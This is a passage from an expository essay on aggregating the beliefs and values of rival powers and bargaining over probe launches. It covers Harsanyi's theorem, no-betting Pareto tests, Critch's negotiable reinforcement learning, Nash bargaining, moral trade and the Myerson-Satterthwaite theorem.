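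0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6

and agrees to fight. But they can't both be 90% likely to win. If X's chance of winning is p, X should expect 4p − 3 and Y should expect 1 − 4p. These add up to −2 whatever p is, because one power always gains 1 and the other always loses 3. X should want the contest only if p is above 75%, and Y only if p is below 25%, so no shared forecast would make both want it.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) calls unanimity "spurious" when the parties prefer the same option for incompatible reasons. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1 and dying at −5, so both want to fight if each is at least 85% sure that he will win.

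If the powers had a common prior and thought carefully about each other's willingness to fight, they would back out, as the traders in Milgrom and Stokey's theorem do. The contest can therefore happen only if the powers have different priors or ignore what each other's consent implies.

Even a small difference in belief can be enough. Suppose X thinks there is a 30% chance of a solar storm next year and Y thinks there is a 20% chance. Under one plan, X gets a disputed moon if the storm comes, or if it doesn't come but a die shows 1 or 2. Otherwise Y gets the moon. Each gives itself a 53% chance of getting the moon, so both prefer this plan to the same plan with their roles swapped. Mongin proves that, under the standard theory of subjective probability, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, any difference in their beliefs makes infinitely many such agreements possible.

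### Harsanyi's theorem

Spurious unanimity causes trouble for anyone who has to decide on behalf of several powers, such as a joint council or an AI system that they own together. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how such a decision-maker should combine its members' aims. It has four conditions:

1. Each member maximises expected utility.
2. The group's decisions also maximise the expected value of some utility function.
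3. Everyone uses the same probabilities.
4. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions:

group utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The fourth condition is a version of the Pareto principle, which requires a group to respect its members' unanimous judgments. Under this condition, the group's score for an option can depend only on how well off each member expects to be. The second condition requires the group to score a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their scores. If it gives one outcome a 4 and the other a 10, it must give the toss a 7. The only scores that meet both requirements are weighted sums, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect any choice.

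The theorem doesn't specify the weights. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that someone who didn't know which member they would be should consider each equally likely. With equal weights, the group would score the contest between X and Y at −1 for any shared forecast, so it would cancel the contest.

### What goes wrong when beliefs differ

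Without a shared forecast, the group must combine its members' probabilities as well as their utilities. Suppose it adopts some forecast between X's and Y's, and weights X's utility by w and Y's by 1 − w. It also wants to approve every contest that both powers want. If the winner always gains 1 and each power is 90% sure that it will win, both want any contest in which the loser would lose less than 9. If the group adopts X's forecast, it must give X's utility at least the following weight.

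| Loss to the loser | What each power expects | Weight that X's aims need |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | +0.8 | 50% |
| 3 | +0.6 | 81% |
| 6 | +0.3 | 95% |
| 8 | +0.1 | 99% |
| Just under 9 | Just above 0 | Almost 100% |

A compromise forecast makes the problem worse, because at 50% the group would reject any contest in which the loser lost more than 1, however it weighted the two powers' aims. The group can approve every contest that both powers want only if it adopts one power's forecast and gives all the weight to that power's aims, which makes that power a dictator.

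*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that a group can meet three conditions only by always taking its beliefs from one member. First, the group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. Second, if all the members hold the same belief, the group must hold it too. Third, the group must never choose an option if every member considers another at least as good and some consider it better.

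Hylland and Zeckhauser sought a rule that would work for any set of members. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, showed that the difficulty arises even for one particular set. If the members' beliefs or values are varied enough, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. A stronger Pareto principle also requires the group to side with any member who has a preference when the rest are indifferent. The group generally cannot meet these requirements unless the members share either their beliefs or their values.

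This problem can arise even when everyone is rational. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a wider class of preferences, so letting the group use its members' beliefs more flexibly does not remove the problem.

### When unanimity should count

According to Mongin, most theorists respond by still requiring the group to be rational but giving up the rule that it must follow every unanimous preference. He supports the same conclusion more directly with an example. An international organisation will build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-modernising neighbour if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and customs to end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect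 only a little more traffic. Mongin thinks the organisation should give their agreement no weight, because a preference matters only through the reasons for it, and these reasons conflict.

His argument does not show that the bridge is a bad idea. It leaves the organisation to decide for itself, which is a serious gap if the parties are rival powers and no neutral organisation exists.

Mongin also applies the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both think the bridge worthwhile on balance. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. That seems to go too far, at least for powers making deals with one another. Most treaties serve different aims for different signatories, and none of them need be wrong about what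 the treaty will do.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to respect unanimity only between options for which all members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the group would give X a 50% chance of winning the contest and score the contest at −1. The drawback is that a group may overrule a choice that every member supports.

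Averaging probabilities can also make a group ignore what its members' combined evidence shows. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) illustrates this with an example about horses, adapted here to probe designs. Suppose exactly one of three designs works. One power's tests have ruled out the first design and another's have ruled out the second, so each power gives the third a 50% chance. Both therefore think that building only the third design is as likely to succeed as building the other two. Since they agree on these probabilities and are indifferent between the two plans, the group must be indifferent as well, even though their combined evidence proves that the third design works.

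*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proposes combining values by a weighted sum but beliefs by a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. This gives the third design a probability of 100%. It also means the group reaches the same beliefs whether it combines them before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose two powers are at 80% and 20%, and then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true. They move to 94% and 50%, which average 72%. If the group had averaged their beliefs beforehand, it would have moved from 50% to 80%. With geometric averages, the answer is 80% either way. But a single power that wrongly rules something out would rule it out for the whole group.

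Pivato and Tchouante (2024) argue in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that the choice of averages distracts from a more basic mistake, which is using one theorem to settle both what the group should believe and how it should weigh its members' interests. The first is a question about evidence, and the second is a question of ethics. They derive the weighted sum of utilities from choices that depend on events about which even people with very different beliefs almost agree, such as a late digit in a precise measurement. This does not constrain the group's beliefs. A separate theorem keeps those beliefs within the range of the members' own, but does not determine where in that range they should be.

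### A test for bets

A group with no joint decision-maker may only need to know which agreements to distrust. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) compare two mathematically identical trades in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. In one, a woman who prefers apples swaps fruit with a man who prefers bananas. In the other, two people who disagree about next year's oil price bet a dollar on it. Both trades please everyone involved, but one of the bettors will lose money, whereas the fruit swap depends only on tastes, which can't be mistaken.

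They propose that an agreement should count as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief, even one that nobody actually holds. In their example, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of making $10 million and a 10% chance of losing the $1 million invested. An investor puts the chance of success at 30%, but offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain $0.8 million, and she no longer has to risk her own money. Any shared estimate above one in six would justify the deal for both, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

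Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the agreement whichever party's belief is used to evaluate it. The tests give different results for a contest with milder stakes, in which the winner gains 3 and the loser loses 1. If X and Y both thought X had a 50% chance of winning, each would expect to gain 1. But X believes it is 90% likely to win, and under that belief Y would expect to lose 0.6, so the contest fails the stricter test.

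| Agreement | Do both want it? | Would both want it under some shared belief? | Would both want it under each party's belief? |
|--|--|--|--|
| Contest: winner +1, loser −3 | Yes | No | No |
| Contest: winner +3, loser −1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start-up investment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An outsider can apply the no-betting test of 2014 without knowing what anyone believes, but must know the parties' utilities, which powers may also conceal. The test is lenient, since it can accept an agreement even if the belief that justifies it is absurd. It can only reject agreements, so it does not help in choosing among those that remain.

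Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow when the parties don't have precise probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who consider the same range of probabilities possible and still reach a spurious agreement. Bringing the powers to the same range of estimates may therefore not be enough to prevent spurious agreement.

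### Letting the parties bet

Some would object that powers should be free to act on their own beliefs. If two parties both want to bet, a group that stops them makes both worse off by their own estimates. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out what fully respecting such wishes would mean. He considers two parties, perhaps nations, that could build one AI system to serve both instead of competing to build separate ones.

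In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not follow this policy.

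Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other would be better for one party, by its own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Any such policy maximises a weighted sum of what the two parties expect. Each party's expectation is an average over the observations that the machine might make, weighted by the probabilities that this party gives them. For any particular observation, the machine must therefore maximise

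w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

where w is a party's original weight, P is the probability it gave to that observation, and E is the utility it expects afterwards. Multiplying w by P has the same effect as changing the weights. If the parties share their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, the weights stay fixed, and the result is Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose X and Y start with equal weights, and X gives an event a 90% chance while Y gives it 30%. If the event occurs, each weight is multiplied by the corresponding probability, giving 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total of 0.6 gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the event does not occur, the new weights are 0.125 and 0.875. If five such events occurred in a row, X would have 99.6% of the weight. A Bayesian comes to trust the better of two theories in a similar way, but here the better predictor also gains influence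 over what the machine tries to achieve.

The result holds for any number of parties. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that it has implications for treaties and joint ventures as well as for machines.

### Would the powers accept the drift?

Each power has a reason to accept at the start. Before the event in the example, X and Y each expect their own weight to average about 69%. They can't both be right, because the weights always add up to 100%. The cake policy has the same flaw. It fails the no-betting test because, under any shared belief about the colour, Alice and Bob together expect 30 from the bet and 40 from splitting the cake. Critch's theorem shows how the powers can get everything that their differing beliefs make attractive, including some of what the no-betting test is designed to exclude.

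The drift in weights is less risky than it may appear, because a power that dreads losing everything can express that in its utility function. If Alice and Bob valued half a cake at 28 instead of 20, the bet would still be worth only 27 to each, so the efficient policy would be to split the cake whatever its colour, even though the weights would still shift.

Even so, powers have good reasons to hesitate before accepting the rule. A power that had lost most of its weight would be tempted to seize or sabotage the machine, and its partner would have to plan for this. The rule would also favour the power with the best forecasting systems, though better forecasts don't make its aims more deserving. Two powers that expected equal forecasting success might accept this, but one that knew it was behind in AI would probably prefer fixed weights.

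Critch points out other gaps. A machine that served one party and ignored the other would also be Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't make a deal fair, or even acceptable. Parties might also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement. The theorem assumes that each party already knows the other's beliefs and no longer wants to revise its own. If Bob has evidence that Alice lacks, she might do better to trade some of her weight for it than to bet against him.

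### Pooling estimates before bargaining

The last point suggests that the powers should pool their evidence before they bargain over any remaining disagreements about values. If pooling convinced X and Y that each had an even chance of winning the original contest, each would expect a payoff of −1 and neither would fight.

Powers should share their evidence and not just their conclusions. They can agree on a probability and still miss what their combined evidence would show, as in the earlier example of the two software changes.

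Pooling evidence won't remove differences in priors, and a power that expects to bargain afterward may distort the evidence it shares. The powers could apply the no-betting test to any agreements they still find attractive after pooling. They might still allow bets on their remaining differences if the stakes were small and nobody else bore the losses, but a war between two powers that are each confident of winning would meet neither condition.

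A serious objection to this order is that some useful agreements depend on the parties' ignorance. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two groups of voters with opposite views on an amendment. Both support a two-thirds voting rule, because each believes that more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side. The unanimity is spurious, but the rule might still be worth having. If the groups compared their information first, the one that then expected to lose might refuse to adopt the rule.

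How much this matters depends on whether the powers can pay one another. Suppose the contest in which the winner gains 3 and the loser loses 1 is a binding arbitration. If pooling shows that X has a 90% chance of winning, X expects +2.6 and Y expects −0.6, so Y will withdraw. But X could keep Y in by paying it 1.6, which would leave each expecting +1. After pooling, no payment could keep both powers in the contest in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 3, because together they always lose 2. So if payments are possible, pooling ends only the agreements that would have left the parties worse off in total.

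Insurance is an exception. Two powers that fear ruin might promise to share food if a solar storm destroys either one's harvest. Once their combined evidence shows whose harvest the storm will destroy, the safe power has nothing to gain from the promise, and the other may have nothing to offer in return, so they should make the agreement before they pool their storm forecasts.

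## Settling a difference in values by bargaining

Once the powers have pooled their evidence, their remaining disagreement is mostly about values. They can't settle it by showing that one power is right about the launch, so they have to ask what each would accept. A power that wants to launch may hold back because the others give it something it wants more, and a power that objects may consent for the same reason, without either having to change its mind about the launch.

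Economists model such a negotiation with a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they fail to agree. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff that the country will charge on European goods. If the talks fail, the country stays out and keeps its old tariff. Because an agreement needs everyone's consent, any party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing to agree, so no party will accept less than it would get there.

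The feasible set also includes lotteries. Suppose X and Y can each work on a project of their own, which is worth 4 to its owner. If both worked on the same project, it would be worth 10 to its owner and 3 to the other power. Either joint project would leave one power worse off than working alone, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives each power an expected value of 6.5. The example is adapted from Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), an essay on deals between people with different moral views. If the choice recurs, the two can take turns. If one power can compensate the other with something divisible, Ord thinks this will usually serve them better than a coin toss.

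### Two rules for dividing the gains

Most negotiations have many possible agreements that both sides prefer to none. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked which of them two rational parties would choose if they were equally skilled at bargaining and knew each other's preferences. His answer rests on four conditions:

1. No other feasible agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
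2. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
3. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement.
4. If the parties would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it and has the same disagreement point.

Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the agreement that maximises

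(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is a party's utility from the agreement and d is its utility at the disagreement point.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that failure to agree is worth 0 to each party and the agreement with the largest product of utilities is worth 1 to each. No feasible agreement then has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and otherwise the agreement worth 1 to each party would have a product above 1, the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. The first two conditions require the parties to choose the agreement worth 1 to each from that larger set, and the fourth requires them to choose it from the original set too.

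Nash illustrates the rule with Bill and Jack, who barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill hands over the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because if he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and their product would fall from 60 to 56. The rule doesn't require a unit of Bill's utility to equal a unit of Jack's. This suits powers that value things as different as harvests and untouched skies, and a power can't get more by claiming that everything matters to it ten times as much.

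The fourth condition has drawn the most criticism. Suppose X and Y are dividing 100 units of energy, each values every unit equally, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Then they discover that X can't use more than 50 units. The even split is still available, so Nash's rule still selects it. According to *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025), critics object that the parties must stick to their choice even if losing some options has greatly changed the balance of bargaining power.

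Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule by replacing Nash's fourth condition. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. X could hope for at most 50 units and Y for 100, so X gets 33 and Y gets 67, two-thirds of the maximum in each case. Their replacement condition requires that new options never leave a party worse off if they don't raise the most the other party could hope for.

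There is a case for each rule here. X has less to hold out for than before, so a realistic forecast might well be that it gets less. An arbitrator might reply that X was never going to get more than 50 units, so it shouldn't get less for losing options it wouldn't have used. Two powers that both want a fair deal could therefore still disagree about which rule is fair.

Risk aversion is a disadvantage under both rules, because a party that fears ending up with nothing will concede more to avoid it. In one version of the tariff example from Kıbrıs, one side values every percentage point equally, while the other is risk averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. Nash's rule gives the risk-averse side 33% of what is at stake, and the rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky gives it 38%.

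A game analysed by the economist Ariel Rubinstein gives some reason to expect real bargains to end near Nash's solution. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a prize, which loses value for both with each round of delay. If each round reduces its value by 10%, the party that goes first proposes to keep 53%, and the other accepts at once. As the parties become more patient, the result approaches Nash's solution. A weighted version of Nash's rule covers parties with unequal bargaining power. It raises one party's gain to the power p and the other's to the power 1 − p before multiplying them, though the theory doesn't determine p. If p is 0.6, two parties dividing energy would split it 60 to 40.

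### Paying for restraint or for consent

Suppose the five powers can transfer resources to one another, and a unit of resources is worth the same to each. One power is keen to launch, and the other four would each lose 1 if it did.

If the keen power would gain 2 from a launch and is free to go ahead, it will do so unless the other four offer it something better. The disagreement point is +2 for the keen power and −1 for each of the others, a total of −2. Without a launch the total is 0, so an agreement on restraint creates a surplus of 2, or 0.4 for each of the five powers. The keen power should end with 2.4 and the others with −0.6 each, so each of the four gives it 0.6.

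If the keen power would gain 7 but needs everyone's consent, the disagreement point is 0 for all. A launch would create a surplus of 3, which is 0.6 each when split equally. The keen power launches and pays each of the others 1.6, which covers their loss of 1 and leaves them a gain of 0.6.

| Gain to the keen power | Starting right | Launch? | Payment | Keen power ends with | Each of the others ends with |
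|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | Free to launch | No | Each of the others pays 0.6 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | Needs consent | No | None | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Free to launch | Yes | None | +7 | −1 |
| 7 | Needs consent | Yes | Keen power pays 1.6 to each | +0.6 | +0.6 |

A majority vote blocked both launches, but with side payments the launch that benefits the group goes ahead and the harmful one doesn't. This is true whichever right the powers start with, though the starting right decides who pays. The economist Ronald Coase made the same point in 1960 about cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops. If the rancher and the farmer can bargain freely, the size of the herd won't depend on whether the rancher is liable for the damage, but their incomes will.

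The equal split follows Nash, who found that two bargainers with a common currency should make the same profit. With five parties, other divisions are defensible. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, mentions the Shapley value, which gives each party the amount it would add to the group by joining, averaged over every possible order of joining. For the launch with a gain of 2, it gives the keen power 2.6 and takes 0.65 from each of the others. The keen power does better because every deal on restraint must include it, while no single one of the others is essential. Any three of them would lose more from the launch than the keen power would gain, so they could pay it to hold back without the fourth. For the launch with a gain of 7, every power's consent is essential, and the Shapley value is 0.6 for each, the same as the equal split.

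Nash's paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. A veto puts the powers in that position. If the keen power is free to launch, the other four start the negotiation facing a loss that they can at best reduce.

If a power can't afford the payment a bargain requires, the starting right can determine whether a launch happens as well as who pays. Suppose a launch is worth 7 units to a large power but would alter a region of space that a small power wouldn't give up for less than 10. If the small power has a veto, the large one won't pay 10 for something worth 7, so there is no launch. If the large power is free to launch, the small one would have to pay it at least 7 to hold back, but it owns only 3, so the launch goes ahead.

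### Who sets the starting right

With no authority above the powers, the starting right may reflect what they can do. A power that can launch probes in secret can act even if a treaty forbids it, and powers that can reliably shoot down probes can block launches without needing a treaty. A legal right changes the disagreement point only if the powers would respect or enforce it after talks failed.

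The powers could still agree on a right in advance, ideally before any of them could launch and before they knew which of them would want to. Weitzman hoped to set his voting threshold the same way.

The choice between a veto and freedom to act depends partly on what happens when talks fail. In the example above, failure under a veto blocks a good launch, a loss of 3, while failure under freedom to act allows a bad one, a loss of 2. If talks are equally likely to fail under either rule, a veto is better when harmful proposals outnumber beneficial ones by more than three to two. Irreversibility strengthens the case for a veto, because the powers can waive a veto later but can't recall the probes.

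Whether powers start with a right to launch or a right to veto launches also affects how they behave before the talks. Ord worries that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, a power that is free to launch might build probes it doesn't want to use so that others will make it an offer. Its rivals would need what Ord calls counterfactual trust, or confidence that it would have launched without a deal. A power with a veto might instead be tempted to object to everything and wait for offers.

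A veto over anything a power dislikes would also be too broad, since a power could then demand concessions from its neighbours in return for tolerating their religion. The powers might limit vetoes to irreversible steps with physical effects on others. They could still dispute this limit, because a power that wants the galaxies left untouched would say that a launch in any direction takes something from it.

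Many people would say that whoever causes the harm should pay. Coase argued that harm is reciprocal, since preventing the launch would harm the power that wants it. He was right that either choice harms someone, but this doesn't show that both powers deserve equal protection. If payments would lead to the same decision whichever power holds the right, efficiency can't determine who should hold it. The powers then need some view of what each is entitled to, and they may disagree about that as deeply as they do about the launch.

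### What makes differing values tradable

A payment in resources works for any dispute as long as everyone wants resources. Differences in the parties' moral views can also make trades possible, which Ord calls moral trade. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals and somewhat about poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something that matters more to them, and both think the world is better for it.

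Even direct opponents can trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to give both to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still appeal to both of them if their estimates differ. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each sees the original plan as equivalent to $500 for their own side. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign. Similarly, a power about to build probes and a rival about to build interceptors might both spend the money on defence against asteroids instead.

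In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some reasons for trade to fade as technology advances. For example, investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree less often about the future. But differences in what people value would remain.

Bargaining is simplest when powers want different places. Suppose most people want a future that looks good by ordinary moral standards, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. Forethought's essay suggests that the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then get nearly everything it wanted. Groups may also want different kinds of places, such as rocky planets to live on or beautiful regions to preserve.

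Powers can also trade across time. A power that discounts at 1% a year values 2 units of resources a century from now at about 0.74 units today, so it would give them up for 1 unit now. A power with no time preference would take the other side of that trade, because waiting would double its resources.

Different attitudes to risk can serve the same purpose. In the earlier gamble, a launch would either double a power's 100 units or cut them to 20. The cautious power would exchange this gamble for any certain amount above about 80 units, and the bolder one would trade as many as 128 for it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* notes that two cautious powers can also gain by sharing risks, as long as their fortunes don't rise and fall together.

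Finally, powers may care about different features of the same thing. Tomasik imagines a race to build the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each has a 50% chance of winning and values total victory at 100, each expects 50 from the race. But if the ecologists care most about large animals and species diversity, the welfarists could remove most of the suffering by getting rid of the animals the ecologists would miss least. Such a deal might be worth 60 to each side. Forethought's essay uses the term "hybrid good" for something that serves two views at once, such as a society of people who are both very happy and very wise.

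So far, people have rarely traded on moral differences outside politics. Legislators often trade votes, and during the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters do the same. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of legal doubts. Ord thinks moral trade could bring large gains, though probably not on the scale of ordinary trade. Powers negotiating a treaty would be more like legislators, who know one another and have many issues to trade.

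Tomasik suggests dividing up the universe before the first probes leave. The powers could each take a region, or they could agree on a single design for all the probes, so that no power could cheat by settling more than its share. Later negotiations would be very slow, since sending representatives to a congress at the centre of our supercluster of galaxies and getting its decisions back could take 110 million years.

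### Values that leave little to trade

Some powers may want the same resources for incompatible purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about trade between powers that don't discount the future and that value each extra galaxy as much as the last. If two such powers want to fill space with different kinds of minds, they probably can't do much better than keep their own shares. Similar values can make trade harder. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either might find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

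Views on which more resources are always better may become more common. As people get richer, they satisfy the desires that have a limit and are left with those that don't. Reflection could also lead more people to adopt views without a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a bargain struck today might satisfy many people with few resources, while the same people might be much harder to satisfy once they were extremely rich. This is an argument for bargaining early, though powers that do so will know less about what they want.

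A power may even prefer a fight to an even split. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of getting all matter has an expected value of half the maximum. He thinks such agents are rare. Powers that value each galaxy equally would be indifferent between an even split and an even chance of getting everything, but they would still lose from a war that destroyed resources. If war destroyed 20% of the resources, each power would expect 40% from fighting at even odds, compared with 50% from an agreement to split them evenly.

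Bargaining is hardest when one power finds any occurrence of something intolerable. Suppose it values a universe in which nobody has altered another star system at 1,000 and any other universe at zero. It would give up almost anything to prevent the first launch, but once that launch has happened it would give up nothing to prevent a second. If another power insists on at least one launch, nothing either offers can reconcile them, so no feasible agreement is better for both than disagreement.

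But a strict moral rule doesn't always prevent trade. Ord points out that many rules restrict only what the person who holds them does, not what others do. Someone who refuses ever to lie can still make deals that don't require lying, and is a more reliable partner because of it. People tend to become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when someone offers them money. According to Tomasik, they are more willing when the other side makes a concession on something it holds sacred. A power that refuses to sell its consent to a launch might give that consent in return for a permanent reserve of untouched galaxies.

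### A shared successor

AI-governed powers might go further and settle all their future disputes at once. *Values handshakes*, a page on LessWrong, describes superintelligences that avoid a war by merging into one. The merged system would weight each side's values by its strength or its chance of winning. Both sides might be able to predict the winner, which would make fighting pointless, and merging would avoid whatever destruction a losing superintelligence could cause. If the merged system controlled all their resources, neither side could launch alone.

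By Harsanyi's theorem, a successor that respects both parents' aims should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, at least if they have the same beliefs. Weights proportional to the parents' strength, though they seem a natural choice, can produce a very different result from a proportional division. Suppose both parents value every galaxy equally and their weights are 60% and 40%. Each galaxy adds 0.6 to the sum if it is used for the stronger parent's aims and 0.4 if it is used for the weaker parent's, so the successor will use every galaxy for the stronger parent's aims.

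Diminishing returns make the result less extreme but don't remove the problem. In another version of Tomasik's example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, so a fight is worth 80 and 20 to them. The best available compromises follow the formula

ecologists' utility = 100 − (welfarists' utility)² / 100

| Arrangement | Ecologists | Welfarists |
|--|--|--|
| Fight | 80 | 20 |
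| Successor with weights of 80% and 20% | 98 | 12.5 |
| Nash's solution | 89 | 33 |
| Successor with weights of 60% and 40% | 89 | 33 |

If the weights equaled the odds of victory, the welfarists would get less from merging than they expect from fighting, so they would refuse. The parents would do better to bargain over the outcome first and then find the weights that produce it. Power still affects these weights, because a better chance of victory improves a party's disagreement point. At even odds, the ecologists' weight would be about 45% instead of 60%.

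A party can also gain influence by being useful. Tomasik imagines one AI that wants paperclips and a weaker one that wants staples. If the weaker AI knows how to fit paperclips inside its staples, it can offer to do so in return for more than its share of the resources.

A merger would require each parent to know what it wants and to show this to the other. A coalition of states may not have a single utility function, and an AI-governed power would struggle to prove its aims. The merger would also fix values that the parents might later want to refine. They could instruct the successor to keep working out what each would want on reflection, but each would then have to trust the successor's method. A treaty that covers only launches is less ambitious, but the powers could correct it if they found they had misunderstood their own aims.

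### Those with nothing to bargain with

In all these schemes, the parties that could do best without an agreement tend to get the most from one. Tomasik accepts that compromises of this kind amount to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid this. The moral objection is that a power's strength has nothing to do with whether its aims deserve to succeed. The objection is even more serious for animals, future generations and people whom no power represents. They can't refuse a deal, so the bargaining parties don't need to offer them anything.

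Suppose the keen power would gain 7 from the launch, the other four would lose 1 each, and beings outside the negotiation would lose a total of 5. The five powers still gain 3 between them, so they agree to the launch and divide the gain, although it does more harm than good overall.

Tomasik defends power-weighted compromise on the grounds that the alternative is usually a fight. In the table above, the weaker side gets 33 from Nash's solution and only 20 from fighting. This is a good argument for a weak party that has some chance of winning, but it doesn't help those with no chance.

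Another reply is that someone with bargaining power may care about those who have none. Victoria's deal with Paul helped animals, which had no part in making it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a minority concerned about digital minds could bargain for much better treatment of them if the majority had to give up little to improve their lives. This may be the most realistic hope for many of those without power, but it depends on someone with bargaining power caring enough to give something up for them. The essay warns that there is less likely to be such a person if only a few people hold power.

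Power-weighted compromise can also limit the influence of terrible views. Tomasik considers a farmer who thinks Black Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Opponents of slavery are now so much stronger that a compromise would give him almost nothing. But two centuries ago, the same kind of compromise would have given slave owners a great deal and the people they enslaved almost no say.

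A better reply separates the bargaining from the rights that the parties bring to it. If a representative of the outsiders had a veto, the launch above would have a total value of −2 for the six parties, so no set of payments could make it acceptable to all of them. The powers could still trade freely over everything else. But they would have to grant the veto themselves, and they would probably do so only if enough of them already cared about the outsiders or feared that they might one day be as weak.

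## Why bargains over restraint can fail

A deal that would benefit every power can still fail, because rivals have reasons to hide what they want and to break promises once circumstances change. The bargains described so far assume that the powers know what the others want and will keep their promises.

### Hidden values

Suppose one power is free to launch, and a rival would like to pay it to hold back. The first power would gain g from the launch, and the rival would lose h. Each knows its own figure, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They should make a deal whenever h is greater than g. If they always did, their average combined benefit would be 1/6, counting cases without a deal as zero.

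Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure for bargaining over an object produces every worthwhile deal if the buyer and seller both act in their own interest, either can walk away after learning what the object is worth to them, and no outsider contributes money. The theorem can also be applied to bargains in which one party buys restraint from another instead of an object.

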